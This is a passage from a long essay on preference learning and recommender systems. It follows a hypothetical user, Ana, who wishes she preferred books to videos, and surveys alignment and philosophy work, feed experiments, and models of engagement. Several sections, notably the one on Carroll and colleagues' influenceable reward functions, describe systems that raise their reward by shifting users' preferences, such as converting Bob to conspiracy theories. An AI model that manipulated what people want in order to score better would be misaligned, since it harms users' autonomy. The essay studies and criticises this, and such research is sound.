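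Some meta-preferences could keep increasing their own weight. Suppose Ana thinks that her wishes about herself should count double. If this preference applied to itself, its weight would go from 1 to 2, then to 4, and so on without limit. Armstrong's example is "I want a simple moral system", which is itself a simple preference, so acting on it would also strengthen it.

To prevent this, he ranks meta-preferences and lets each one affect only those below it. Ana's principle could double the weight of her wish to prefer books, but not its own weight. He also always starts with a standard method of combining preferences, which a meta-preference can alter but can't use to dictate the result. For example, "give simple preferences extra weight" is allowed, but "make the final utility function simple" isn't.

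Armstrong admits that the ordering doesn't cover everything. Many people dislike having values imposed on them, and they would reject a machine's account of what they really want partly because it came from a machine. He thinks involving people in the construction might help.

### What there is to find, and whether to respect it

Steiner, who thinks of preferences as patterns we use to describe people, replied that once we have chosen a procedure for learning values and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to discover or check the answer against. In his view, the best a system can do is model people as they would want to be modelled. Armstrong answered that people have no consistent preferences, so the system should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties. Their views are close, since Armstrong also says that we construct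 the utility function, but the disagreement affects what counts as an error. If Steiner is right, a system that misreads Ana has used a model she would object to, rather than missed an existing fact about her preferences.

His longer response, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, raises the practical difficulty that values show up only in descriptions at a certain level of detail, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system rewarded only for accurate predictions will tend towards finer detail, and could predict every movement of Ana's thumb without representing "loves reading". The level of detail also affects how a preference extends to new cases. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but someone who wants to keep their organs as they are would not. A reader objected that people learn the values of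 foreigners quite well, even though no two brains store ideas in the same way. Steiner answered that people do this by learning the foreigners' concepts, which is much harder to do from a snippet of behaviour.

Steiner also doubts that we should take people's meta-preferences at face value, because what people say about how to reason would often be disastrous if a machine followed it.

The computer scientist Wei Dai had a related worry that many people's meta-preferences are bad. Dai would be less concerned if Armstrong's method started from a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill. But if there are moral truths, and people's meta-preferences lead them to different conclusions, most people will be wrong, and the method would lock in their errors.

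Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give less weight to the meta-preferences and more to the ordinary preferences. He added that some versions of moral realism allow different moral truths for different people, and that he would defer to a particular moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it. He aimed for an adequate result because he doubted that a best one existed.

The first reply helps with Jim, who believes in favouring his own race and wants to lose his pull towards equality. If the system discounted his meta-preference, he would keep that pull. But somebody has to decide that the meta-preference is bad, and Jim won't agree. Armstrong accepts that the utility function of a bigoted person will be bigoted, so that judgement can't come from the method alone. Designers who make the judgement for Jim are acting on their own values, perhaps rightly, and should say so.

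### Deferring to an idealised self

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what we would want if we knew more and "were more the people we wished we were". The last condition gives wishes like Ana's a direct role. Armstrong's method uses her wish to adjust the weights of her current preferences, while Yudkowsky's uses it to work out what she would want if she were more the person she wishes she were.

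If the improved Ana loves books, she might want a shelf of long novels for her own evenings, which the actual Ana would read reluctantly or not at all. So we have to be careful about what we ask her. Railton avoided this problem in Lonnie's case by asking what the informed Lonnie would want his actual, dehydrated self to want. Armstrong is also wary of relying on such hypothetical selves. He thinks their circumstances are too unlike ordinary life for their preferences to count directly, although if someone wanted to follow their own extrapolated volition, that wish could count as a meta-preference.

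The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been attracted to the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value, but he sees serious problems with it. One is deciding what counts as idealising. Suppose that reading a certain novel turns most altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. Should your ideal self have read it? You might call it brainwashing before you read it, but afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes. If there is no independent truth about what is valuable, there is no other way to settle which description is right.

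People are often as conflicted about how to reflect as about anything else, and they can be mistaken about it, so appealing to their own opinion may not settle the question. Carlsmith also raises a version of Watson's objection. If you want a colleague to fail and wish you didn't, why should your ideal self keep only the wish? This is the most important objection for Ana's case. We wanted to know how much authority her wish has, and a method that starts by making her more like the person she wishes to be already gives it a lot.

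Another possible test is whether the ideal self approves of the method that produced it, but this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to care about what they now think matters.

Full information doesn't remove the difficulty either. A being who knew everything would be so unlike Ana that its interests might mean nothing to her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand, and who says that making happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The order in which someone learns things may also matter. Ana might end up devoted to fiction if she spent her first free year with a keen novelist, but might not if she spent it with a film-maker.

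Different ways of idealising a person might reach the same conclusions, or at least agree on much. As Carlsmith observes, hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. A preference learner could use such agreement. If nearly every plausible improved version of Ana would want her to get enough sleep, the system can act on that with some confidence while leaving open whether she should love novels.

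Carlsmith concludes that people can take advice from their ideal selves but don't have to obey them. One of his friends was distressed that the friend's own idealised self might turn out to be a villain, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could refuse to follow it. If Carlsmith is right, part of what Ana wants doesn't exist yet, so a system can't infer it. She may have to decide whether to become a reader, and a system can't do that for her by predicting her choice. One reader of Carlsmith's essay added that how far people should defer to further reflection depends on how settled they are, because someone with no firm views has much to gain from it, while someone with deep convictions could lose something they care about.

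### Preferences as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the trouble starts when we treat preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values in three stages. A person first evaluates the options in several separate ways, then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. Ana might judge videos better for resting and novels better for understanding people, and after a hard day she might give rest more weight. If she then chooses videos, we can infer how she weighed the two that evening, but not that she has stopped valuing what novels offer.

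Sometimes the weighing fails because a person can't compare the options, and then no single utility function can represent their preferences. If Ana has no answer to whether a restful life or a well-read one would be better, a system that calculates an answer for her will push her towards a life she hasn't chosen.

They conclude that preferences are information about what people care about and shouldn't be the target. They argue that current practice already works this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers, people usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy. Their "preferences" are evidence about the standard of helpfulness that developers want the chatbot to meet.

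Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging a general assistant by the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants or pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and it leaves room for those values to change without manipulating the person. A system that met this standard would try to find out what Ana sees in reading, much as Watson's account of values suggests, rather than ignore her remark or start filling her evenings with novels.

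The standard is less helpful when someone's preferences change for reasons other than learning. If Ana found out that novels bored her, her new preference would be better informed than her old one. But if her tastes drifted, or she chose to change them, neither preference would be better informed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which one a system should serve. They leave it to society to work out what good assistance involves. That seems right politically, but a designer may have to decide how much Ana's wish should count before society has settled the question.

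### Learning from reflective conversation

Language models have made it practical to ask people for their reasons. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps someone work out what they mean by a value and then judges behaviour by that meaning. The person names a value, such as respectfulness, and explains whether several varied examples of behaviour show it. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might have overlooked. The person responds and may change their mind.

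The system then asks the person about the example whose label is most uncertain and adds the answer to its data. If it gives probability p to "respectful" and 1 − p to "disrespectful", the uncertainty is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two probabilities. This is 1 when both are 0.5, and 0.2 when one is 0.9. Choosing examples this way is loosely similar to asking Ana the question most likely to change our plans.

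Blair and colleagues tested this with 30 people. Twenty-one judged whether a character gathering apples in a simple computer game was respectful to its neighbours, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid harming someone. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 new cases. The system predicted their labels 9–12% more accurately than a similar one that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue. The participants differed a good deal over what was right, which supports learning a separate model for each person.

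This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the labels came after the conversation, so the dialogue may have improved the predictions partly by shaping the opinions the system had to predict. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat this as a general problem with asking people what they prefer. It hardly matters for respectfulness in a game, but it matters a great deal for Ana, who might leave such a conversation believing that she had always longed to be a reader.

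The participants were also judging how a machine should behave rather than saying what they wished to be like. To test the method on wishes like Ana's, researchers would need to talk with people about a preference they want to change, predict which kinds of help they would accept, and ask them weeks later whether the system had understood them. The researchers should also ask people who never had the conversation, to see how much of the wish the conversation had created.

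## Recommending what people wish they preferred

Ana's app is a recommender system, meaning it chooses what she sees next from far more videos than she could watch. Researchers have used such systems, sometimes with thousands of people, to compare recommending what people currently prefer with recommending what they wish they preferred.

Large platforms mostly rank posts by how likely someone is to react to them. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives a simplified scoring formula that weights the chance of a like by 1, a comment by 3 and a share by 10. Expected viewing time also raises the score, and likely clickbait lowers it. A post that annoys Ana into replying can therefore outrank one she quietly likes.

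Brown argues that such signals can't reveal second-order desires. Suppose someone stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds. They may enjoy videos like it, or they may find it eye-catching but think it a waste of time. They may be watching it because they hate it, or their spouse may have started talking to them. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that a better recommender would have to ask people what they want it to recommend. This is convincing for clicks and viewing time, though we can learn more from other behaviour, as when Ana pays for a lock.

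### How more engagement can mean less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers a platform that only wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. This would be kind if the bowl had held salad, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the crisps away.

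In their model, each user has a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self decides whether to open the app. After each video, it still wants more with probability q. A video is worth v to the considered self while it still wants more and nothing afterwards, and watching one always uses time that would be worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts faster. Each video appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user goes straight on to the next, whether or not the considered self has had enough.

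On average, the user watches 1/(1 − q) videos that the considered self wants and p/(1 − p) that it doesn't. This gives

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the considered self foresees this and never opens the app. Suppose that for Ana, v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| p, the pull on her impulsive self | Videos watched | Net value to Ana |
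|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

An engineer who raised p from 0 to 0.9 would see Ana's viewing almost double and might conclude that she was happier, even though she had lost nine tenths of the benefit. If he kept raising p, her viewing would rise to about 20 videos and then drop to zero once p passed 0.91. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

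The engineer couldn't avoid the mistake by measuring sessions more carefully. If the videos had no pull on Ana's impulsive self but held her considered interest for longer, with q at 0.95, she would also watch 20 on average, and they would be worth 20 to her.

Platforms shouldn't make everything easy to stop watching either, because good videos are often hard to stop watching too. Suppose each video is worth 2 + p instead of 2. Ana then does best when p is about 0.68, which gives her 14.7 points from about 12 videos. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.95, by which time she gets no points.

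*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media sessions that people regret, found that the gap between intended and actual use predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Ana might not regret a long evening of videos at all if she had planned it.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but their model counts only those of the considered self, which assumes that this self has authority. That assumption suits the outcome reading, but on the conflict reading the losses in the table would be smaller. Like Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, this one gives no value to having a different preference.

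In the model, Ana returns to the app as readily for 1 point as for 10, so her returning shows only that the app is better than nothing. This limits what a platform can learn by tracking whether people return instead of how long they stay, even though the considered self decides whether to open the app.

### Recommending articles by actual and ideal preferences

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender built on the preferences people say they would like to have. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 posts linking to news articles and asked two questions about each, answered on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained a separate set of models on the answers to each question.

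In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. From these ratings, the models predicted which of ten other articles each person would most want to read, and which they would ideally most want to read. The researchers then recommended one of these two picks, or a random article, to each participant. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people who were recommended one of the predicted picks and for whom the two predictions differed. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to pick an article about a paternity scandal.

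| Result (ratings on a 7-point scale) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had turned it down, so the lower rows include them too. People who got the article they ideally wanted enjoyed it less but thought it had done them more good.

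The effect on willingness to return is small, at 0.18 points, and is based on what people said after a single article. The researchers also picked the ten articles partly for the gaps they produced between the two answers, which favoured large differences. However, Khambatta and colleagues point out that technology companies have much richer data and could probably predict ideal preferences better than the researchers did.

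It's hard to say which reading of the wish the second question measured. Ana might give an article about pensions a high "ideal" score because she thinks reading it would be good for her (the outcome reading) or because she'd like to be someone who finds pensions interesting (the higher-order reading). Or she might mean that in an ideal world she wouldn't be too tired to read about pensions. Khambatta and colleagues define an ideal preference as one a person desires to hold, so they had something like the higher-order reading in mind, but participants saw only the question and may have understood it differently.

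The results fit the outcome reading better. The recommender gave people the article without giving them the taste for it. Someone who wanted the taste would have gained little from this, yet people felt better off on average. But some may have felt that reading the article was a step towards becoming the sort of person who reads such things. Researchers could check by asking people, as we asked Ana, whether they would still wish they wanted to read the article if they were going to read it anyway.

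### What people say they want from a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested Twitter's engagement ranking. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then judged every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

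The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24) than the most recent tweets. Users liked its selection slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on Twitter, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

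Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 for whether the user wanted to see tweets like it, and kept the ten that scored highest. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. It also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, but about as many on the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

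People got more of what they said they wanted, which included hearing less from their opponents. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and Milli and colleagues suggest that people might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if there had been any. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets sharply reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. But the researchers chose that rule, so the variant no longer followed users' preferences alone.

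They also asked only what people wanted to see. A man who enjoys attacks on his opponents but wishes he didn't could truthfully answer "yes" about a tweet attacking them, and his wish would not affect the feed.

In a newer study, done after the platform had become X, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of individual posts (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 715 American users let a browser extension collect their feeds and filled out an inventory of 19 values. 404 Media reports that the meaningful mismatch between people's values and the posts they engaged with appeared in their replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. People seem to reply mostly to argue, and the platform counts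 those replies as interest.

This narrows Brown's complaint. If likes and reposts usually match people's values, a platform could remove much of the mismatch by giving replies less weight, without having to ask users anything. That wouldn't help Ana, because she doesn't post replies to argue with the videos she watches.

### Feeds built from stated values

Several recent projects let people set the aims of their own feeds. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a browser extension that lets users choose which of 78 values they want to see more or less of in their X feed. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, and the extension reorders the feed to match the user's choices. In an experiment with 257 people, those who could choose from all 78 values described what they wanted more precisely than those given a set from a single theory of values.

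In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) ranked users' own feeds by the users' stated values and tested whether they could tell this version from the engagement version. According to the project page, people succeeded 76.1% of the time when the ranking used a single value and 63.4% when it combined several, while guessing would give 50%. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ranking by people's values can therefore change a feed almost completely, but someone who balances several values may hardly be able to tell that the feed reflects them.

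Recommending what people wish they preferred is difficult partly because people leave things out when they describe what they want. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm they can stand. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. They had 400 people describe an ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics mattered and which kinds of post would spoil it. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and the rest had no preference. A comparison group, which got similar instructions but no interview, split about evenly between the feeds from their first and second attempts.

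The interviews helped most when the first description left out something specific to that person. This supports starting with an open question and following up, as we did with Ana. But nearly three in ten people were less happy with the feed after explaining themselves at length.

A single interview also isn't enough when someone's clicks keep shifting the feed back towards old habits. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built *Compass*, an extension for YouTube's short videos that asks people for their views while they watch. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a standing instruction to avoid video games. It then removes such clips, adds others the person has asked for, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's recommendations.

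Fifteen people took part for ten days, eight with Compass and seven with a version that left them to take the initiative. Videos that people wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of viewing time with Compass, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% with the other version. Compass users revised their instructions an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times for the others, some of whom forgot that the system existed. But Compass users did not rate their time as significantly better spent. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. People might also have preferred to spend the time on something other than short videos, even ones they wanted to see.

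### Whether people mean what they say

When asked what feed they want, people may describe one they'd be proud of. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) tried to reduce this problem in a study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Of the 38 people who were eligible and used social media for news, 34 said they wanted better news than they engaged with. The researchers asked 20 of these to design a feed for an imaginary person, so that their choices wouldn't be a way of presenting themselves. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-driven feed did, and thought the result was more satisfying. But this method may only replace one distortion with another, because a feed designed for somebody else reflects what we think is suitable for them, and the experiments on the true self suggest that such judgements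 depend heavily on our own values.

Khambatta's experiment is open to the same doubt, because people can also call their time "well spent" to look good. Most of us would be reluctant to admit, after reading about personal finance, that we'd have preferred to read about the paternity scandal. The payment result is slightly better evidence, though nobody actually had to pay.

Viewing time in the Compass study is harder to explain as an attempt to make a good impression. With Compass, people spent about one and a half times as long on each video of the kind they had said they wanted as on each of the others. Without it, people spent nearly equal time on the two kinds. Some of the participants using Compass evidently liked what they had said they wanted, and their old feeds had rarely offered it.

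Ten days is too short to show whether they would keep coming back, and a poll offers only an ambiguous hint. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but that the heaviest users prefer the algorithm by 44% to 38%. This may be because algorithms serve the heaviest users best, or because those users have the strongest habits, in which case their preference doesn't tell us what they wish they preferred.

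### What it costs the platforms

In Khambatta's experiment, recommending what people ideally wanted reduced the share who chose the recommended article by almost a quarter. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds built from users' stated intentions, mentions a larger test, run by Meta in 2020, of feeds closer to chronological order. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, a drop that a company that sells advertising would need a good reason to accept.

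Changing a feed's aim doesn't always reduce engagement. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, describes a trial in which 9,386 people used either altered feeds or their usual ones on three platforms for six months. The altered feeds reduced political polarisation without reducing engagement. However, researchers chose the aims of those feeds, so the trial doesn't show whether following each user's own ideals would reduce engagement. Following those ideals may also increase polarisation. Epstein warns that feeds ranked by people's stated values could do little more than echo their tastes (Stanford University, 2026).

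Platforms have begun to offer some control anyway. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a feature that lets people choose the topics they're interested in, and *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes one that lets them add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot. The Compass study suggests that most people will forget about such controls unless something reminds them.

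Topic controls also fit only some wishes. Most of the instructions people gave Compass were about subjects such as music production, and few were about how much or how compulsively they watched. If Ana told a chatbot like Facebook's that she wished she preferred reading, it might add books to her interests and show her short videos about novels. She might enjoy them and even find something to read. But to help her spend more evenings reading, the company would have to accept that she would watch less.

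## Helping a person change without steering the change

Suppose that a year from now Ana loves books, hardly opens the video app, and thanks the friend who helped her. Or suppose that the app keeps improving its recommendations, and by then she loves videos more than ever and has forgotten that she once wished for anything else. She would be content in either case, so if we judged each change by what she would say about it afterwards, we would approve of both.

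### Which self should judge

The same problem arises for nudges. A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option without taking any away, for example by listing the healthier dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a government may nudge people if they would judge themselves better off afterwards, after seeing the relevant evidence and thinking clearly about it.

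Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes up an objection that L. A. Paul raised with Sunstein: some nudges change what people value. Suppose a government nudges a man who would rather stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes Sunstein's test that nudges should make people better off by their own judgment, but only because it changed the values he judges it by.

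The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It is harmless when it persuades someone to go for a run. Pettigrew adapts one of her examples to show how it can go wrong. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, and waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had it, but that is plainly no reason to conceive now.

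We could let the earlier self judge instead. This would rule out the feed's effect on Ana, but also many changes that people have reason to welcome, including much of growing up.

Requiring both selves to approve looks like a fair compromise, but Pettigrew has a case against that too. Someone is deciding whether to adopt and rates the two possible lives like this:

| When they give the rating | Life without children | Life as a parent |
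|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After becoming a parent | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood before adopting and would still prefer it afterwards. But after adopting they would rate their life at 12, whereas if they remained childless their rating would stay at 120 and they would feel only slight regret. If we ask only which life each self prefers, we miss how much each self values the life it gets.

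### Weighting earlier and later selves

Pettigrew worked on this problem after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He suggests thinking of a person as a group of selves at different times, with the present self deciding on behalf of the whole group. The value of a possible life is then a weighted average of the ratings that the selves in that life would give it.

If the unhappy parent gives the present self three quarters of the weight, becoming a parent is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Staying childless is worth 120, so they should stay childless. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man now rates parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would rate parenthood at 128 if he adopted. With the same weights, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, so he should adopt even though he would currently rather not.

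On Pettigrew's view, people owe each of their selves some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to future selves who will bear most of the consequences. Beyond these obligations, they can choose the weights themselves, and can give less to a future self they hardly recognise.

To apply this to Ana, we have to assume that she rates evenings on the same scale before and after any change. She now rates an evening of reading at 10 and an evening of videos at 6. If she changes in the way she wishes, she will read and rate the evening at 12. If her feed changes her preferences, she will watch videos and rate the evening at 14.

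| Change | Rating before | Rating after | Average with equal weights | Average with 0.2 on the earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she wishes for | 10 | 12 | 11 | 11.6 |
| The one her feed produces | 6 | 14 | 10 | 12.4 |

The wished change wins only if the earlier self gets more than a third of the weight, so it wins with equal weights but loses to the feed when the earlier self's weight is 0.2. If Ana weighted each self by how long it would last, and the new taste arrived next month and stayed for forty years, the earlier self would get much less than a third unless she also counted the years she has already lived.

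Pettigrew accepts a nudge if the weighted averages favour it both before and after it happens. We earlier valued leaving Ana as she is at 6.4 an evening. If she always gives three quarters of the weight to her current self, the feed's change is worth 8 beforehand and 12 afterwards, both above 6.4, so it passes. It would fail only if her earlier self had more than 95% of the weight. The change she wishes for also passes, so the test doesn't distinguish the help she asked for from influence she didn't ask for.

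### What the wish adds to the weights

The averages don't show that Ana asked for one of these changes. If a stranger secretly gave her a drug that made her love books, the ratings could still be 10 and 12.

Pettigrew could reply that the selves in his theory rate whole histories, including how a change came about, so Ana's present self can give a lower rating to a life in which a feed remade her. But her present self's rating has a weight of 0.2, so she would have to lower it from 6 to less than 2 before the wished change scored higher. A big enough gain in later contentment could outweigh almost any objection she made now.

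Her wish may also affect the weights. If she already identifies with the reader she hopes to become and finds the devoted video watcher alien, she may give the watcher less weight. If she gave the reader 0.8 and the watcher 0.5, the wished change would win by 11.6 to 10.

We can treat Ana's wish much like a patient's consent, as permission for other people to help bring about a certain change, and use the weights to advise her on whether to go through with it. I would not treat the wish as just one more number, and neither would most doctors. A surgeon who operates without consent can't make up for it by leaving the patient delighted.

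Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that wishes about preferences often change along with the preferences themselves. Whether Ana loves books or videos, she will be glad that she does. This is a serious objection to using her wishes to decide which life is better. It is a weaker objection to relying on her permission, which has to come from her as she is before the change.

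It also matters who changes a person's preferences. Many liberals hold that people are autonomous if they endorse their own aims on reflection, and Pettigrew points out that someone the government nudged into parenthood could easily meet this standard. He objects to such a nudge because it lets a government, or anyone else with great power over people's lives, shape what they want. He would allow it only if there were strong evidence that the person would have set the same aims after thinking about them. The same objection seems to apply to a company that chooses what millions of people watch.

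### When a machine's actions alter what a person wants

Engineers often describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the machine takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A reward function R, which never changes, scores each step, and the machine looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward.

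Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The total to maximise becomes

the sum, over every step t, of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

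and someone has to decide which θ to use at each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The original Bob scores this at −100, but it turns him into someone who scores it at 100. If each round is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three rounds total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the system does best by converting him. They say that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

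They compare eight objectives. The table applies each of them to Ana and her app.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana's on each evening | The app turns her into the viewer who rates her evenings at 14 |
| Final reward | Ana's at the end | The app does the same, and her objections along the way count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Ana's today | The app holds her to today's tastes, even if she later has good reason to change them |
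| Natural shifts reward | That of the Ana who would have developed without the app | A love of books that she could reach only with help counts for nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana's on each evening, but the app may not affect how her tastes develop | The app may not help her to love books |
| Myopic reward | Ana's tonight, ignoring every later evening | The app won't offer help that takes weeks, and tonight's videos may still change her |
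| Privileged reward | That of whichever Ana the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose for her |
| ParetoUD | That of every Ana she could become, each with a veto | The video lover vetoes the reading course, so the app does nothing |

The initial reward looks promising if Ana already ranks book evenings first, because it would stop the app from shifting her preference towards videos. But it does badly if she ranks videos first and wishes she didn't. Unless her reward function includes a bonus for being motivated by a love of books, the app will keep giving her videos. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants and keeps acting on that. If he initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even when he was about to question them.

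Acting on someone's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences will last. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If his assistant helps him become one, he will hate being one. A reward based on his initial preferences still favors making him a poet and keeping him at it, although he would rate every later step at −10.

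Designers might hope to prevent unwanted influence by having the system plan only a short way ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a result that gives this hope some support. In their simple setting, the person can change only once and can't change back, and each step is scored by how the person feels about it at the time. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. For example, suppose Ana could get at most 10 points of enjoyment an evening if unchanged and 14 once converted, but would lose 100 points during the conversion. The extra enjoyment would make up for that loss after 25 evenings, so an app that planned only a week ahead would not convert her.

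But a system with a short horizon also overlooks later harms. It will use clickbait because clickbait gets attention now, even though it makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues mention this as one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons.

More fundamentally, the numbers may not determine whether an influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example can make the influence look desirable, even if the mathematics stays the same. Suppose a student hates practising the violin, but the teacher insists and the student comes to love it. The student's ratings could match Bob's exactly. So we need to know something about how the change happens, which their model can express only indirectly. They suggest letting the reward function evaluate the move from one θ to another.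 Ana could then give a high score to becoming a reader through a course and a low one to becoming a viewer through her feed, but designers would still have to decide which Ana's scores to use.

### Judging a change by how it comes about

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed judging a change in preferences by the process that produced it instead of by the result. She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. A recommender system shows Finley, who had no opinion about jazz, a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

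Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up loving jazz, so whether loving jazz is good can't explain the difference between their cases. According to Ammann, the difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case falls somewhere in between, because nobody coerced Finley, but the system served a company's interests and may have exploited habits that are hard to notice or resist.

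This account fits Ana. Like Daniel, she has an inkling that books offer something she hasn't yet appreciated. The philosopher Agnes Callard regards such an inkling as a real but incomplete reason for trying to acquire a taste. A reading course that Ana can leave at any time respects her inkling, but her feed doesn't, even if she never feels pushed.

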